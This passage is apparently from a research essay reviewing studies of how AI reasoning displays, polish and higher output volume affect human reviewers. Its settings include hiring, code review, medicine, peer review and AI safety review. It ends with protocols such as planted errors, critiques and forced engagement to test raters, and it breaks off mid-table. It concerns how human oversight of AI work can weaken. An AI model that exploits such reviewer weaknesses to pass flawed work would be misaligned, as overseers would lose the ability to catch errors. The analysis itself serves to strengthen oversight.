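Many chatbots now show some of the model's reasoning before its answer. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested what this does when users know something the AI doesn't. In the study, 752 people acted as hiring managers with advice from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI saw scores for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which mattered more than either other score, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it. For each candidate, participants made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision.

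One group saw one paragraph of reasoning, another saw three, and the rest saw only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking". When participants had the extra information, their final decisions about candidates matched the AI's 77.3% of the time without reasoning, 81.3% with one paragraph and 81.7% with three.

The spinner lasted as long as the brief reasoning took to appear, so waiting time can't explain the difference between those two groups. The extensive reasoning took longer to appear, but neither the extra text nor the extra wait had a detectable effect on agreement.

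Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that visible reasoning crowds out what people know. The personality score improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, but by only 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning. However, they report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy on the first 20 candidates, when relying on the AI was a good idea. A group that starts more accurate has less to gain, so a smaller improvement doesn't necessarily mean that people's final decisions were worse.

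The study did not report separately how often participants accepted right and wrong recommendations. Each extra agreement adds a correct decision if the AI is right and a mistake if it is wrong, so four more agreements in every 100 decisions could change accuracy by up to four percentage points in either direction. The study is good evidence that reasoning made people more likely to agree, but it doesn't establish that reasoning made them worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

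Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) did report the two rates separately in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave 125 high school graduates eight hard math, physics and chemistry problems each, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. Five groups of 25 each saw the answers presented in a different way, and participants earned a bonus for correctly judging which answers were right.

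| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that full reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, so it did help them tell the two apart. Those who saw a summary, or arguments on both sides, accepted somewhat more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance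 of both, and the increase was larger for right answers.

These differences may not be reliable either. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so the gap would have to change by roughly 19 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and the largest change was about 15. The experiment doesn't show that explanations made people worse at telling correct AI work from incorrect work, but it is too small to show that they helped.

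The study gives some reason to doubt that easier reading always increases acceptance. The full reasoning was long and raw, and participants were less likely to find it helpful than the summaries, yet they accepted slightly more answers when they saw it. When they called the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, compared with 35.6% when they didn't. But they rated its helpfulness after judging the answer, so they may have called it helpful because they had already decided to believe the answer.

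Clear presentation can also help people follow the reasoning they are checking. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) turned long reasoning traces into interactive diagrams with expandable summaries. The 18 people in the study understood the model's reasoning more accurately and with less effort than when they read the raw text. Understanding an argument makes it easier to find mistakes in it, but the study did not measure whether people found more of them.

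### How is safety review different?

Safety reviewers check AI work in which a mistake could do serious harm. The work might be code that controls medical equipment, an agent's report of the changes it made, test results for a new model, or a written argument that the model is safe to release.

Safety reviewers should be harder to mislead than casual users. A person asking a chatbot about a tax rule may know little about tax, spend a minute on the answer, and have no easy way to test it. Reviewers usually know the field, and they know that a mistake could have serious consequences. They can often run the code, ask for the original records, or refuse approval until someone answers their questions.

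Reviewers may have to look for rare mistakes in a large amount of competent work, often under a deadline. Some of the most important claims are also hard to test. A reviewer can run a program on thousands of inputs, but can't directly test how a model will behave in every situation after release.

Speed also affects reviewers by increasing the amount of work they have to check. Whether the text streams makes little difference to them, because they rarely watch an AI agent write. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week to check 20 changes to a program, and one change in 20 has a serious flaw. Suppose the chance of finding a flaw after *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−t/20), so each extra minute helps less than the one before. With 30 minutes per change, the reviewer finds 78% of the flaws and misses about 0.22 a week. If AI doubles the number of changes, the reviewer has 15 minutes for each, finds 53%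 of the flaws and misses about 0.94 a week. The number of missed flaws more than quadruples, even though the same proportion of changes are flawed.

No published study seems to have varied the speed or polish of AI work in a real safety review. The closest evidence comes from ordinary code review, medicine and scientific peer review.

### Code reviewers have more to check

Programmers usually propose changes to shared code in a pull request, which someone else can review before the changes go in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

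The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. There were so many more pull requests that human reviewers still commented on about 1.7 times as many as before, but the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold. AI reviewers took over much of the checking, reviewing 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%.

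Reviewers showed little sign of being especially lenient toward AI-written code. After the company set the target, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. Reviews seem to have become thinner mainly because there was more to review overall. The share of changes that programmers later reversed did not rise, which counts against a sudden fall in quality, but this measure misses flaws that nobody has found.

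*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular open-source projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and only about 16% had one involving a human. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

The trend extends to the people building AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source projects from 224 organizations. Reviewers looked at about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those with detectable use. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code fell by 64% for pull requests with detectable AI use and by 54% for the rest. Some of the rest probably used AI too, since the detection methods catch only part of it. Even so, the large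 fall in both groups suggests that the look of AI-written code isn't the whole explanation.

### Do reviewers get used to AI-written code?

Reviewers might also check less carefully after seeing many acceptable changes from the same source. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents over seven months in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth to 0.79 in the latest tenth.

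Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think that more approvals and fewer comments together point to habituation. But we would expect the same pattern if the code had improved, because reviewers would have less to complain about. All four main agents received updates during the study. Without an independent measure of the code's quality, the results can't show whether reviewers missed more flaws.

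Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 61.1% of the 239 software practitioners surveyed said they required more evidence before approving AI-written code than human-written code. 43.9% said they would block approval of AI-written code while doubts remained, compared with 19.4% for human-written code. Being less willing to approve code doesn't mean reviewers are better at finding its flaws, and people don't always do what they say in surveys.

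Some of reviewers' behavior fits what they say. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. Other evidence is harder to interpret. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) reports that AI agents tended to write redundant code instead of reusing existing code, yet reviewers' comments on their work were less angry than comments on human work. The paper suggests that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant, but reviewers may simply not bother to get angry with a machine.

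### Code that is hard to read can also hide errors

Easy reading is probably not the main danger for code reviewers. In the best experiment on this, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh, Sovrano and colleagues had 385 developers review either simple or complex code and decide whether to accept a proposed revision, which was labeled as coming from a human or an AI. Developers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no reliable effect.

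This fits Wen and colleagues' earlier experiment, in which training made programs harder to read and evaluators accepted more wrong ones. A reviewer who can't follow the code may rely on other signs that it works, such as a clear description or a few passing tests. Difficult code with a polished description may therefore be the riskiest combination, but this is an inference, since Singh and colleagues varied the code and the label but not the quality of the description.

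*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that when an agent's description of its pull request had more structure, reviewers responded faster and the whole process took less time. Good structure did not guarantee acceptance. Faster responses could mean that reviewers understood the change sooner or that they checked less of it, but the agents that wrote clearer descriptions may also have made simpler or better changes.

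### Doctors and wrong advice

Medical studies give a better idea of how experts respond to mistakes, because researchers usually know the right answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, first on their own. They then saw an AI's answer with citations to medical sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answers.

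Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. The table shows how often they switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one, and how often they gave up a correct answer when the AI was wrong.

| Physician's view of the citations | Corrected their mistake when the AI was right | Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong |
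|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 15 of 23 (65.2%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) |

The clearest result is again a greater readiness to accept the AI's answer. Physicians who saw support in the citations were much more likely to change their own, whether the AI was right or wrong. The gap between helpful and harmful changes was also smaller, at 12 points instead of 26, but the right-hand column has only 48 cases, so that difference could easily be chance.

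A source that supports an answer is a good reason to believe it, so a citation is more than polish. When most of the physicians who rated a question saw support for the AI's answer in the cited sources, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. Relying on the citations was therefore reasonable, but it left physicians poorly protected when a source only seemed to support a wrong answer. The researchers also didn't assign citation quality at random. Physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it.

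Other studies have found that explanations don't reliably protect doctors from bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that written explanations made physicians agree with diagnoses more, even though the explanations contained significant errors. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians who saw inaccurate AI predictions more often treated patients who didn't need treatment and failed to treat patients who did.

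But harm can be rare when the AI is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 12 of 5,264 AI-assisted judgments (0.2%) met a strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. The AI was wrong in only 120 cases, so the 12 harmful judgments are equivalent to a tenth of its errors. A less accurate system could do much more harm even if pathologists checked it just as carefully.

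### Are scientific reviewers taken in by complex prose?

Kusumegi and colleagues used the results of peer review to measure the quality of scientific papers. Reviewers gave lower marks to AI-assisted papers with more complex prose, so the prose can't have won many of them over. The reversal that the study found is therefore not evidence that complex AI-assisted prose hides weak research from reviewers.

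The same reversal appeared for promotional language. Reviewers presumably noticed something else about these papers, such as thin results. They might have scored the papers even lower if the same results had been written in plainer prose, or they might have missed errors in the papers they accepted. Testing either possibility would require a measure of quality that doesn't depend on reviewers.

The number of papers is again the clearer threat to peer review. After researchers began using AI to write, they posted between 36% and 60% more papers, depending on the repository, than similar researchers who hadn't. These estimates aren't from a randomized experiment, and productive researchers may have been quicker to adopt AI. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer learn much from the writing may give more weight to an author's reputation or university. Employers on Freelancer.com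 similarly relied more on reputation scores after AI-written applications spread.

### Does expertise protect reviewers?

Expertise reduces the harm from wrong AI advice but doesn't eliminate it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 40 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

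When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced group was more than twice as likely as the other group to be right, but it was still wrong more than half the time. Some of the drop in accuracy between good and bad suggestions comes from the help the good ones gave, so the drop overstates how much the bad ones hurt. The two groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so a test with only good suggestions would not have shown the difference.

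Knowing how to solve the particular problem may matter more than general training. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw an answer without an explanation judged it correctly 80% of the time when they said they already knew the solution. When they didn't, they were right about 47% of the time, no better than guessing. The groups are small, but the pattern makes sense because someone who can solve a problem has less need to judge an answer by how it reads.

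Experience reviewing AI work is different from expertise in its subject. The reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study became more willing to approve agents' code as they reviewed more of it. This was sensible if they had learned how reliable the agents were. But someone can review hundreds of changes without learning which approvals were mistakes, since a flaw may take months to cause problems and the reviewer may never hear about it.

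### Applying this to safety review

The evidence applies most directly to AI-written code. Reviewers at AI companies do much the same work as those in the code review studies, so high volume is likely to affect them too. Concluding that they therefore miss dangerous flaws more often is an extrapolation, because the field studies measured comments, approvals and reversed changes. A company might also respond to higher volume by concentrating its reviewers on the code that matters most. Good tests can make polish irrelevant, but only for the behavior they cover.

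The case is weaker for agents' reports of their own work. An agent might report that it fixed a login bug and added three tests, all of which pass. A reviewer can easily confirm that the tests pass, but has to read them to learn whether they would catch the bug. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites research in which AI agents' notes on their changes focused more on what had changed than on why, which would make it harder to check whether a change was a good idea. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also had to decide whether the evidence that came with an answer supported it, but assuming that code reviewers would make similar mistakes means extrapolating from medicine to software, and from citations to test results.

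Existing studies apply even less directly to evaluation results. A report might include a clear, accurate table showing that a model refused 99% of dangerous requests, even though the requests were too easy or the scoring was too generous. A reviewer needs access to the requests and the model's answers to check for either problem. Scientific peer review is the nearest comparison, but Kusumegi and colleagues' results don't show how often reviewers miss such problems.

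Applying this research to written safety arguments requires the most extrapolation. These arguments are often long and depend on judgment, and no single test can settle whether the conclusion is right. In these respects, reviewers are in a similar position to Steyvers and colleagues' participants, who couldn't check the answers and trusted longer explanations more. But those participants were laypeople reading about a hundred words on a quiz question, while a safety reviewer may have weeks to read, colleagues who disagree, and a duty to look for faults. A safety argument may also be long because it addresses more objections, which is a good reason to find it more convincing. Length and polish plausibly make reviewers somewhat readier to accept such an argument, but nobody has measured by how much, or whether reviewers also become worse at distinguishing sound arguments from unsound ones.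 To measure that, researchers would need arguments with known mistakes, which is one reason to plant errors in some of the material that reviewers check.

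## Which protocols could correct these judgments?

An organization that collects votes on AI answers or reviews AI work can change how answers appear, how they read, what it asks raters to judge, how they judge it, and what help they get. Many of these changes make raters trust AI answers less. This helps little if raters become equally suspicious of right and wrong answers, so each change needs to be tested on answers that experts have already checked.

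### How to tell whether a remedy works

The *area under the curve* (AUC) measures how well ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. The curve plots the share of right answers a judge accepts against the share of wrong ones, as the judge becomes less strict. A simpler way to calculate the area is to pair every right answer with every wrong one and find the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher rating, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

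Suppose a rater gives three right answers 9, 7 and 6 out of 10, and three wrong answers 8, 5 and 4. The right answer has the higher rating in seven of the nine pairs of right and wrong answers, so the AUC is 0.78. A warning then makes the rater take two points off every rating. Average trust falls, but the AUC stays at 0.78. If the rater instead learns to check citations and lowers only the 8, which went to a wrong answer, to 5, the AUC rises to 1.

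The AUC doesn't measure how readily a rater accepts answers, which matters a lot in a safety review, so researchers should also report how many right answers and how many wrong answers people accepted. For preference votes, they can pair a right answer with a wrong one and count how often voters choose the right one.

Measuring small improvements takes many checked answers. If two groups of raters each judge 400 right and 400 wrong answers, and each group's AUC is around 0.7, the difference between the two AUCs has a margin of error of about 0.05.

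### Making answers arrive in the same way

Copilot Arena and BigCodeArena already hold back the faster answer until both are ready. The drawback is that everyone has to wait for the slower model, and the wait would be much longer with a model that reasons for a minute.

A chatbot arena could show both answers at the same pace. It would buffer the text and display it at 600 words a minute, the pace that participants in Zhou and colleagues' experiment found most comfortable. A model that writes 80 tokens a second produces roughly 3,600 words a minute, so the display wouldn't catch up with it. The arena could start showing both answers once the slower model had written its first words. A 400-word answer would take 40 seconds to appear, which would annoy people who prefer to skim, but a button that reveals the rest of both answers at once could help them without favoring either model.

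Operators also need to record what voters see, because a bug can change the display, as one did on compar:IA. Chen and colleagues recommend either showing every answer under the same conditions or recording and adjusting for differences in caching, streaming pace and the display of reasoning. They had only the server's timing records, and suggest that logs of what each visitor saw would be better.

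Adjusting for a difference is easier than equalizing it, but it can remove real differences in quality. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an arena that streams both answers as the models write them and includes the difference in loading time in its Bradley–Terry model. Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Adjusting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. But the Claude models with extended thinking also won more often on difficult questions, so some of their extra loading time was probably associated with better answers. Scale AI suggests that users may take a wait as a sign of thought, but acknowledges that unmeasured factors could explain the pattern. When Chen and colleagues used congestion to separate the effect of waiting from that of content, they detected no benefit from waiting.

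No one seems to have published a test of whether holding answers back or showing them at the same pace makes votes more accurate. Both methods hide how slow a model is, so an arena that wants to rate the whole service should also publish waiting times and follow-up rates.

### Rewriting both answers in one style

To reduce the effect of polish, a third model can rewrite both answers, for example as plain paragraphs of similar length. Rewriting only the more polished answer would be a mistake, because language models change more than they are asked to. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever else it was meant to change. A comparison between an original and its rewrite therefore reflects these extra corrections as well as the intended change.

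Reber and colleagues rewrite the text twice, once to change a feature and once to change it back, and then compare the two rewrites. Both rewrites have had their typos corrected, so the effect of those corrections cancels out. They proved that this gives the right answer on average if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score adds to the effect of the feature. They tested the method on reward models, not on people.

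A rewriter's unintended changes are less likely to cancel out when the answers come from different models. If one answer contains an arithmetic error and the other doesn't, a rewriter that fixes such errors helps only the first.

Rewriting can add the confident tone it is supposed to remove. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five language models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Paraphrasing changed how certain the scientific sentences sounded in 37.5% to 64% of cases, depending on the model, and rewriting them as news did so in up to 75%. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. One model turned a possible explanation for a chest X-ray into a definite one. Better instructions reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

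These rates are approximate, because another language model judged certainty and people agreed only weakly with one another about it. In the medical task, one Claude model raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, so a method that rewrites twice needs especially careful checking.

Rewriters can also invent evidence. In *CLEAR* (2025), Llama 3.1 improved people's written arguments, but when an argument contained references, the model sometimes added made-up ones.

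Someone who doesn't know which model wrote an answer should compare each rewrite with its original, claim by claim, and note anything the rewriter added, dropped, corrected or made more certain. The study should report how many rewrites failed this check for each model, since discarding failed rewrites could leave an unusually good or bad sample of a model's answers.

An average rating can hide serious errors in a few answers. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), people compared original and altered answers on a five-point scale, where 3 meant equally good. For rewrites that changed length or sentiment, the researchers tested whether the average was within 0.30 of 3. That is a sensible check on overall quality, but if 5% of rewrites gained a serious error and scored 1 while the rest scored 3, the average would still be 2.9, well within the limit.

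Some evidence suggests that putting answers in a common style helps, though it comes from AI judges. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), language models favored their own answers less after another model rewrote all the answers in one style, but the preference didn't disappear. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student solutions that AI graders had badly misjudged and put them in a standard format. The graders still badly misjudged 88.9% of them, so presentation was not the main problem.

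Rewriting also removes any help the original layout gave. A study can measure the overall effect of presentation by showing the originals to half the raters, chosen at random, and the rewrites to the rest. Checking the claims is likely to cost far more than generating the rewrites.

### Asking about claims before the overall verdict

A rater who is first asked "Which answer is better?" can easily judge by style. Researchers could instead start by showing raters a specific claim by itself, such as "You have 28 days to appeal a parking fine", and asking how likely it is to be right. The raters would then see the full answers and give an overall verdict.

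Chen and colleagues proposed a weaker version for their experiment on streaming, in which readers would see the answer first but still judge a specific claim before giving an overall opinion. No published study seems to have tested either version on AI answers. Some support comes from research on repetition, in which repeated statements seemed only slightly truer to people who had judged their truth on first reading. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) similarly recommends asking AI judges which answer better meets named criteria and giving them a reference answer, so that plausibility matters less.

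The order matters because raters' impressions of an answer may influence how they judge its facts, as seems to have happened with Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers. Someone who hasn't yet seen the answer can't be swayed by its style, though the wording of the claim may still affect them.

This method takes much more of raters' time. According to Chi and colleagues, programmers on Copilot Arena typically chose between two suggestions in seven seconds. Few would stop to research a claim, so the method suits paid raters better. It can also miss what an answer leaves out. An answer about appealing a fine might make only correct claims but fail to mention that paying the fine ends the right to appeal. Raters therefore need a separate question about omissions. Someone other than the models' developers should choose the claims.

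### Warnings, feedback and planted errors

Warnings are easy to add, but they tend to make people more wary in general. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Spearing and colleagues in which warnings about AI's mistakes lowered trust in AI overall without reducing reliance on particular misleading articles. It also cites Altay and Gilardi, who found that people rated headlines labeled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them.

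A more specific warning might work better, like the one that reduced the advantage of rhyming sayings. For AI answers, it might be "Ignore the formatting and tone, and check the dates and sources", but that is an extrapolation from a result about proverbs.

Feedback shows raters which of their judgments were wrong. But if all the mistakes they see involve polished answers, they may learn to distrust good writing in general, much as Unkelbach's participants, who had learned to distrust clear print, also distrusted repeated statements. Feedback should therefore include polished answers that were right and plain answers that were wrong.

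To give feedback, an organization needs answers whose correctness it knows, which it can get by planting errors. *Is That Clear?* (2026) gave each participant one AI response that followed the instructions and two that broke a single one. The wrong answers must look like ordinary ones, or raters will learn to spot the plants instead of the errors. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) has a useful method for this:

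1. Collect a model's natural response to a question.
2. Have another model combine its style with a right answer and a wrong one, so that the two versions are identical except for the answer itself.
3. Check that they match everywhere else, and that the surrounding text doesn't give away which is right.

Planting errors to test raters works best with short answers. In a program or a safety argument, an expert has to write the flaw for it to be realistic. An organization also needs quite a few planted errors to assess one person. If a rater catches 14 of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 90%.

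*Is That Clear?* also cites research showing that people rely less on wrong advice when it is more worthwhile to check it. Paying raters a bonus for each planted error they catch might have the same effect, but they could earn it by rejecting every answer, so the bonus should also depend on accepting correct ones.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

People can also form their own view before seeing the AI's. In the best-known experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals, pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and choose a substitute. The AI was simulated and was right about the ingredient 75% of the time.

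Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had one of three *cognitive forcing functions*, designs meant to make people think before they accept advice. They had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The three worked about equally well, so the table combines their results for choosing which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Forced engagement |
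|---|---|---|---|
| Right choices, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choices when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forced engagement more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than those with no AI. The overall share of correct choices hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, this implies that correct choices fell from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right. People followed correct advice about 8 points more often than wrong advice when they saw it immediately, and about 19 points more often with forced engagement. This suggests that forced engagement helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice, though they also followed slightly less of the correct advice.

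People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues also report that when people had to choose both the right ingredient and its best substitute, forced engagement mainly helped those who enjoy demanding thought. At spotting the right ingredient, people who enjoy such thought less improved by a similar amount.

Later research gives the approach some support. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which guided reflection, combined with explanations, reduced overreliance and made decisions about diabetes more accurate. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task along with its draft. Some answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some about what would happen if a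 step changed, some about both, and some about neither.

Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, and they didn't increase mental effort. Adding questions about changing a step didn't help further. Participants thought the questions about changing a step were more helpful, so an organization that chose between the designs by asking reviewers would have picked the less effective one. Ghosh and colleagues studied office-style writing, and a reviewer who answers the same questions every day might soon answer them mechanically.

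People who answer before seeing the AI's response sometimes still give up a right answer, as some physicians did in Chanda and colleagues' study. An organization should therefore keep a record of the first answer and send serious disagreements to another reviewer.

The first answer also lets researchers measure the AI's influence. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the switch fraction, which is how often people change their answer to the AI's, and the weight of advice, which is how far they move toward the AI's answer. If a reviewer first puts the chance of a flaw at 40%, the AI's estimate is 80%, and the reviewer settles on 70%, the weight of advice is (70 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40), or 0.75. These measures are not very informative unless researchers also know whether the advice was right.

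### Critiques from another model

A second model could look for mistakes and point them out to the reviewer. This could save a lot of time, especially with long documents or unfamiliar code. But the critique is also AI-written, so it can be wrong and persuasive in the same way as the work it criticizes.

Palod and colleagues' experiment with arguments for and against an answer is the closest test so far, but it was too small to show whether the arguments helped.

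False alarms are likely to be a problem when flaws are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 changes to a program have a serious flaw, and the critic flags 80% of flawed changes and 20% of sound ones. It will flag 4 flawed changes and 19 sound ones, so only about 17% of its warnings will be right. Reviewers who learn this may start to ignore the critic, and those who don't may reject a lot of good work.

The critic may also favor polished answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five AI judges on pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, lists and similar formatting. Four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs. Two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. A critic with the same bias might judge a plainly written safety report more harshly than a well-formatted one.

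A fixed format for critiques could reduce these problems. The critic would quote the disputed passage, state the error in a sentence and point to evidence that the reviewer can check, without giving an overall verdict. Reviewers would see the critique only after recording their own view. Some critiques should contain planted mistakes, because otherwise it is impossible to tell whether reviewers check what the critic wrote.

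### Showing the evidence for each claim

A protocol can also show readers which claims have support. *Is That Clear?* cites research by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely on AI more, while sources helped them reject wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues tested a panel that shows a text's *provenance density*, meaning how many of its claims have been verified and from which sources.

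Eighty-one people without expert knowledge of the topics each read three short texts, about silk, matcha and quantum computing. Some texts were true, and others were polished fabrications with details such as a nonexistent "Hua Dynasty". Each participant saw one text with no aid, one labeled as AI-written, and one with the panel. They rated each text from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual).

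| Aid | Fabricated text | True text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| AI label | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Provenance panel | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

Readers without an aid rated the fabrications slightly higher than the true text, though the difference could easily be due to chance. If the ratings in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the three gaps correspond to AUCs of about 0.44, 0.68 and 0.90.

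The result for readers without an aid is weaker than it looks because the fabricated texts they read were about silk and matcha, while the true text was always about quantum computing. If people find claims about quantum computing harder to believe, these readers could be somewhat better at telling true from false than the result suggests. The panel's results have a similar weakness, since its only fabricated text was about matcha.

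More importantly, the panel was always right, because Zhang and colleagues set it to show strong support for every true text and none for any fabricated one. The experiment therefore shows that people will use a perfect signal. They tested their automatic system separately on 200 answers from GPT-4o mini, 41 of which another model judged to be false. Its AUC was 0.54, with a 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.64, so it was barely better than guessing, if at all. Counting sources didn't help, partly because many sources support popular misconceptions. Checking whether the model gave consistent answers when asked five times worked slightly better, with an AUC of 0.60.

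The checks took about 17 to 26 seconds per answer, which is too slow for ordinary conversation but a negligible delay in a safety review. Newer models may check claims much more accurately. Until someone shows that they do, a panel like this could badly mislead readers, because those who rely on it may stop reading the text critically.

### How to audit a labeling pipeline

An organization doesn't have to guess whether delivery affects its preference labels. It can vary delivery at random on a small share of comparisons, much as compar:IA did by accident:

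1. Select 10% of comparisons at random, and store both answers before showing either.
2. Mark one of the two answers at random.
3. In half of these comparisons, chosen at random, stream both answers as usual. In the other half, show the marked answer all at once and stream the other.
4. Record votes, ties, skipped comparisons and when the text reached the rater's screen.
5. Compare how often the marked answer wins in the two halves.

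The marked answer should win about half of the decisive votes when both answers stream. The number of decisive votes needed in each half is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two win rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For a fall from 50% to 45%, n is 7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560. If 36% of votes are ties, as in compar:IA's sample, each half needs about 2,440 votes.

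The organization would need only 50 decisive votes in each half to detect an effect as large as compar:IA's, a fall from 50% to about 24%, but about 9,800 in each half to detect a fall to 48%. Some people mind instant text more than others, so the organization would learn less from repeated votes by the same few raters than from votes by many different ones. Chen and colleagues accounted for this by grouping votes by visitor when they calculated margins of error.

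If the audit finds an effect, the organization should fix the display. For its old labels, it can either discard comparisons in which only one answer appeared at once or add the measured effect to the Bradley–Terry model, much as style control does for length. A win rate of 45% corresponds to a term of ln(0.45 ÷ 0.55), or −0.20, which is about 35 points on the usual leaderboard scale. This adjustment is sounder than Scale AI's because which answer appeared at once was random, but it may not apply to other kinds of questions or display speeds.

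The same design works for polish if a checked rewrite replaces the change in delivery. In either case, a change in win rate shows only that the feature affects votes. To learn whether the feature makes votes less accurate, the audit has to include pairs in which one answer is known to be wrong.

Raters may object to secret changes in timing. NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better* raises the question of whether designers who use delays to shape people's impressions should disclose the practice. Auditors can tell raters beforehand that the display will vary, without saying which answers are affected.

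### A protocol for a preference study

Suppose a city wants to choose between two models to answer residents' questions about permits, fines and benefits. It collects 1,000 questions and stores both models' answers. City staff check one important claim in each answer, without knowing which model wrote it. Checking all 2,000 claims at five minutes each takes about 167 hours and is probably the largest expense.

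| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Rewrite all the answers in one style and check them against the originals | Tested on AI judges and reward models |
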